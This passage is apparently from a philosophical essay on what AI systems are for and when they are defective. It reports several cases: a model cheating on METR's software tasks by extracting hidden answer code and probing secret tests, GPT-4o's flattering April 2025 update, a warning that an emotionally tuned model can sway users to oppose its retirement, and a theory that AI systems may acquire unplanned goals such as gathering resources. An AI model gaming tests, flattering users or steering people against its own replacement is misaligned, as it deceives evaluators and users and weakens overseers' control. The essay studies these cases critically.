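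It may also help to examine how the system works internally. In another of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but her call fits both. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might find that it calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, which would suggest that she wants the money.

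But this depends on knowing which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asks whether a complete and perfect model of a person's brain would help, and guesses that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it. A theory like Millikan's or Neander's might provide such a rule, but it would appeal to what the parts of the brain are supposed to do, so the observer would need a standard for the parts before she could find one for the whole.

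### Three measurements from one set of runs

A similar choice can greatly change how capable an AI model appears. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had given the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

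By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as expected. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
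|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This figure could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

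The run that extracted the hidden source code is a good example of passing the test but a bad example of solving the task. An observer could describe the model as trying to solve tasks but regularly lapsing, or as trying to pass tests and doing it fairly well. She couldn't tell which description is right by counting how often the model cheats. If it had cheated on every task, a search for departures from its usual behaviour would have found no fault, and an honest run would have looked like the exception.

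METR could call these runs cheating because it had designed the evaluation and knew how it expected the model to solve each task. It also had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. This text might help as Alice's procedure would, if it reflects how the model really reaches its answers. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoided training against this text, because doing so could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

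METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more capable than other leading models, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

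## Disagreement over what an AI system is for

Few people would dispute METR's right to say what its own tests are for. It is less clear who has the right to say what a chatbot is for, because the company that develops it, the businesses that build on it and the people who talk to it all have some claim.

People may disagree about whose purpose determines what an AI system is for. They may agree that a chatbot is for helping its users but disagree about which answers are good examples of help. Or they may disagree about whether the system has ends of its own, apart from what anyone wants from it. These disagreements are easy to confuse, and all of them came up over GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025.

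### The update that flattered

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

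OpenAI trains such updates by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. This update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without each change in turn, which would show how much each one mattered.

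Pre-launch tests had mostly gone well, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI called the result a fault for several reasons. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, and the behaviour raised worries about mental health and emotional reliance. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

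The point about short-term feedback matters for deciding what sort of disagreement this was. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she will resign tomorrow because her manager ignored her in a meeting. It praises her courage, and she presses the thumbs-up button. Three months later, without a job, she wishes it had asked about her savings. She wanted good advice all along, so she mislabelled the answer by her own standard, and OpenAI can call it bad without putting its own purpose above hers. But if she had wanted only encouragement and never regretted the answer, OpenAI would have to say why its purpose should count for more.

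Some users disliked the flattery from the start. One called it manipulation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

### Was the update defective?

The theories of function give different verdicts on the update:

| What sets the standard | Was the update defective? |
|---|---|
| The developers' intentions | Yes. The design was bad, and every copy reproduced it |
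| The training history | Not in its flattery, if training rewarded flattery |
| The average copy of the update | No, because flattery was typical of them |
| The average version of GPT-4o | Probably, because earlier versions flattered less |
| A capacity that an analyst picks | No for pleasing people, yes for advising them |
| The system's own upkeep | The model doesn't maintain itself, so it has no such standard |
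| The user's plan | Yes for someone who wants advice, no for someone who wants a pep talk |

If people pressed the thumbs-up button because an answer pleased them, training selected for pleasing them, as it did when raters rewarded an invented citation that charmed them. But other reward signals favoured answers that were correct and followed the Model Spec. An etiological theorist would probably say that training gave the model several functions and that flattery served one of them at the expense of others.

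OpenAI's own choices added to this history. The update went into general use partly because test users liked it. A few days later, OpenAI brought back the earlier version because it flattered less. Kingsbury's proposal seems to allow that one round of selection is enough to create a function. If it is, copies of the restored version had the function of giving more balanced answers, although copies of the same weights had lacked it a week before. This strange result suggests that one round is too few.

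### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the protests grew again. The protesters were not defending the April update, which had long been out of use. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the name refers to several versions of the model.

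Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 #keep4o posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks, and about 27% described being attached to it. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business, and another insisted that the bond between people and AI was not a bug. The posts contain all three kinds of disagreement. People who found GPT-5 less creative could agree with OpenAI about what a chatbot is for and still think it had chosen the worse example of one. People who claimed a right to choose whom they talk to were disputing whose purpose counts. Anyone who asked OpenAI not to kill the model, and meant it literally, was treating it as something that could lose its life.

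Lai also found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The two groups did not clearly differ in their use of the language of friendship and grief. These are only associations, measured by matching words and phrases, but they suggest that the complaint about choice was partly separate from the attachment.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to sort a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings. Both studies collected posts by the campaign's hashtag, so they show what campaigners wanted, not what most users wanted.

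OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed time to move their work elsewhere and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It was now retiring the model because newer ones had improved in these respects and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage is of all users, it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it. But even if a large majority had moved to newer models, that would not settle the disagreement, since they could still agree that GPT-4o was good at what the others used it for.

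It is also unclear how far to trust the campaigners' judgement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the model has influenced the people who are classifying it. This resembles the gas leak that continues because it knocked out the scientist who would have mended it. But OpenAI, unlike the unconscious scientist, knew about GPT-4o's warmth and chose to bring the model back partly because people liked that warmth. On an etiological theory, then, there is a fairly good case that warmth is one of the restored model's functions, whether or not it was good for anyone. Attachment also doesn't make someone's judgement worthless. A novelist who had worked with GPT-4o every day may have noticed things about it that OpenAI's tests missed.

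### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some people would settle such disputes by ignoring what anyone claims a system is for. Stafford Beer, a management consultant known for his work in cybernetics, wrote in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* that the purpose of a system is what it does. Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions, and adds that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do.

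In *Systems* (2024), the writer Anil Dash interprets the maxim strongly. He recommends starting from the assumption that "the machine is never broken" and that its results are exactly what its designers wanted. This may be a useful corrective for someone who believes every official statement, but as a theory of function it would leave no room for malfunction. It would imply that the function of a stopped heart is to stay still and that the function of the April update was to flatter people.

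Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized the maxim in 2025 and replied to his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the maxim's initials). One of his examples is a hospital that cures about two-thirds of its cancer patients. If its purpose were to cure two-thirds, it should welcome a plan to bring down a rate that had risen to 70%. It would reject that plan, but it would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more people. Alexander concludes that "cure as many as possible" predicts the hospital's behavior, unlike "cure two-thirds". Similarly, anyone who thought that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to flatter people would not have expected the company to withdraw the update within days.

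Alexander's readers defended the maxim. The most popular reading was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden purpose that it achieves. Alexander agrees that we should consider this but objects that the maxim presents it as the only explanation. Aashish Reddy replied that the maxim suits large bureaucracies whose incentives produce bad results, such as a civil service that may see itself as driving innovation while it rewards caution. He then defended the maxim as an often useful heuristic in a post, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*.

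Another reader argued that when managers defend a failing system by restating its aims, but know its results and carry on anyway, they have accepted those results as its real purpose. This seems partly right. If OpenAI had left the flattering version in place for a year, its claim that the flattery was a mistake would have been much harder to believe. But people can accept a result without its being the purpose. New York's buses have emitted carbon dioxide for decades, as Alexander points out, and the city runs them in spite of the emissions. Unlike the maxim, an etiological theory distinguishes a purpose from an accepted result by whether the effect explains why the thing persists.

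The maxim also leaves open which system to observe, and for how long. Someone who watched only the updated model would say its purpose was to flatter people, while someone who watched the whole company until Tuesday would have seen it remove a flattering model. Beer might not have minded this ambiguity. He joked that the purpose of his local railway was to discourage him from travelling by train, and he thought that such cases, however absurd, showed that observers assign purposes to systems. The maxim is easier to accept on this view, but it doesn't help resolve disputes between observers.

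*The purpose of a system is what it rewards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a variant that fits GPT-4o better, because an observer who knew about the new thumbs-up signal might have predicted the flattery before seeing any of it. One commenter objects that cars have purposes although nobody rewards them, and that a system's purpose is whatever its designer intends, even if the designer does the job badly. The variant also gives no single purpose for GPT-4o, because OpenAI used several reward signals and the flattery came from the balance between them.

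### Standards that developers write down

If observing the system doesn't settle what it is for, perhaps the developer can state its purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery before the update came out, but this didn't prevent the fault, and OpenAI admitted that it also had to test whether a model meets its stated goals. The document was still useful afterwards, because OpenAI could point to a published principle that the model had broken, whereas the expert testers only had a feeling that the model was off.

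Publishing a standard, like printing a use plan on a package, lets people find out what the developer means the product to do before they rely on it. But OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, and someone who wants a companion hasn't agreed to OpenAI's view of how a chatbot should treat her. OpenAI partly recognized this after the April update, when it said that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week and promised a choice of personalities and ways to collect more democratic feedback. Users could then choose how warm the chatbot is, while OpenAI kept control over its honesty. This would narrow the dispute over whose purpose counts, but OpenAI would still decide which matters to leave to users.

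Existing models also influence the standards for later ones. OpenAI says feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In effect, the company treated GPT-4o's warmth as exemplary and tried to reproduce it in the successors without bringing back everything else about the old model.

### Borrowing an exemplar from another kind

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses a human exemplar. It suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, then adjusting for the ways Claude differs from such a person. Like Zagzebski's admirable people, the professional is supposed to guide conduct where no complete list of rules exists.

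This works best where people already do the same job. The man who asked a chatbot about his first novel could have asked an editor, and good editors tell authors when a book isn't ready. We don't need a theory of AI to see that a chatbot doing an editor's work should do the same. Good professionals also give a chatbot's developer a standard that doesn't depend on how current chatbots behave.

Using a good human professional as the example works less well where the differences between people and AI systems matter. One editor who slightly overpraises first novels does little harm, and her authors may be grateful. A model with the same habit would give inflated praise to everyone who asked, because all its copies share the same weights. Anthropic's instruction to adjust for differences covers this case, but a good editor's example doesn't show how large the adjustment should be. Comparing the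 unknown fish with other fish had the same limitation.

The choice of exemplar can also decide a dispute in advance. GPT-4o may have been too intimate if it is compared to a good professional, since professionals don't usually befriend all their clients. But many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o described it as a friend, and OpenAI's two weeks' notice might look worse than anything the model did if the exemplar is a good friend. Some of the flattery may fall short by either standard, since a good friend might still have told the woman to sleep on it before resigning.

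Learning from mature specimens of the kind itself would be better, but there may not be any. Wu calculates that GPT-4o lasted 641 days in ChatGPT, including 451 as the default, the longest run of any default model apart from the original. GPT-5 lasted about six months before OpenAI retired it alongside GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than a month later.

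Naturalists can describe how mayflies live, despite their short lives, because each generation lives much as the last one did. AI models are harder to describe this way because developers change their abilities, and sometimes their intended uses, from one version to the next. A later model also replaces the earlier one, so GPT-5's greater ability doesn't make it the mature form of GPT-4o in the way that an oak is the mature form of an acorn. Human professionals provide a more stable comparison, which may be a good reason to use them for now, but it doesn't make them the same kind of thing as AI models.

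### Defective and badly off

The purposes discussed so far all belong to people, but some of the campaigners spoke as though GPT-4o itself had something to lose. Whether a system can be badly off is a separate question from whether it is defective. A hammer with a loose head is defective, but that is bad for the carpenter rather than the hammer. Similarly, the April update may have left some users worse off without being worse off itself.

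The philosopher John Basl has examined whether functions could nevertheless give artefacts interests. In a 2013 paper with Ronald Sandler, he started from the view that living things without feelings, such as trees, have a good of their own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Drought can be bad for a tree, although the tree feels nothing.
2. The best explanation is that natural selection has organized the tree towards certain ends, which drought prevents it from reaching.
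3. Selection of a suitable kind has also given artefacts ends.
4. So artefacts have a good of their own too, and some things are bad for them.

Basl and Sandler count this conclusion against the view. In a paper on machines the following year, Basl called such interests teleo interests, and distinguished them from the psychological interests of beings with minds. He argued that we should treat current machines as lacking psychological interests, and that even if they have teleo interests, nobody needs to take those into account. This fits how people usually treat artefacts, since they throw away working toasters without wondering whether they have done wrong. In his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl used the comparison between organisms and artefacts to argue against giving moral status to organisms without feelings, on the grounds that defenders of that status have no good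 way to include trees and leave out artefacts.

Another difficulty with teleo interests is that we have to know an AI system's functions before we can know what is good for it, so we can't use these interests to work out what the system is for. For example, if training selected the April update of GPT-4o for pleasing people, then flattering them served the model's teleo interests, and OpenAI may have acted against those interests by correcting it. But if the developers' intentions determine the model's functions, it was defective and the correction helped it.

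Parisa Moosavi argues in the opposite direction in *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?* She holds that something must have a good of its own to matter morally for its own sake, and she assumes that ordinary artefacts have none. She finds no reason to think that machine learning brings machines any closer to having a good of their own. She allows that such a machine is possible in principle, but sees no reason to expect one.

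Her argument works against someone who thinks that toasters have no interests but that a chatbot might gain them by learning. It is less effective against someone who accepts Basl and Sandler's first three steps, because that person already doubts her starting point. To answer that person, she would need to explain what gives a tree a good of its own without the explanation also applying to artefacts. The organizational theory could provide such an explanation, since a tree's parts maintain the tree, unlike a toaster's. On that account, current chatbots have no good of their own either.

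### Ends that people impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also groups AI systems with ordinary artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie holds that an AI system's ends likewise come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the long history of the idea that artefacts get their purposes from outside while organisms seem to have their own.

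Fourie adds that an AI system has layers, from the hardware to the trained model to the service people use, and that people can impose different ends at each layer. The training objective may conflict with the developer's plans, and both may conflict with what a user wants. An artefact can therefore fail to do what its makers intended while still working according to its actual structure, as the April update did.

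Fourie's main concern is instrumental goals, which help a system reach some further end. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly flat. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, because these features are necessary only if there is to be a bed. In the same way, an AI system that pursues an imposed end for long enough may need to acquire resources, although nobody gave it that goal. Other unplanned behaviour arises by accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features of complex artefacts, and that people should manage these goals because they can't eliminate them like software bugs.

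The flattery loosely fits both patterns. Pleasing people is an effective way to earn a thumbs-up, but not a necessary one, since a useful answer can earn it too. OpenAI's explanation, in which several helpful changes combined badly, sounds more like the meeting at the market. Explaining why a behaviour arose doesn't show that it isn't a defect. Flattery could follow from the end imposed by one reward signal and still be a defect by the end OpenAI intended. OpenAI also largely removed it by returning to an earlier version. Fourie could accept this, because he recommends changing a system's ends and limits, for example by having it plan over shorter periods.

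Fourie's argument about whether an AI system could have ends of its own depends heavily on classing the system as an artefact. But human design doesn't always exclude such ends. People bred the basset hound for their own purposes, and it still has its own reasons to eat and avoid pain. Fourie could reply that breeders only modified the ends an animal already had, while developers start with random weights. That difference is real, but it concerns the system's origin and doesn't rule out that training or later activity could produce something with ends of its own. An agent that paid for its own servers would be a harder case for him than GPT-4o.

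If some future system did have a good of its own, its performance would be a poor measure of how well off it was. A guide dog can lead its owner safely across every road while exhausted or in pain, and a retired one that has forgotten its training may be content. A vet would assess either dog's welfare by examining the dog, and would learn little from its work record.
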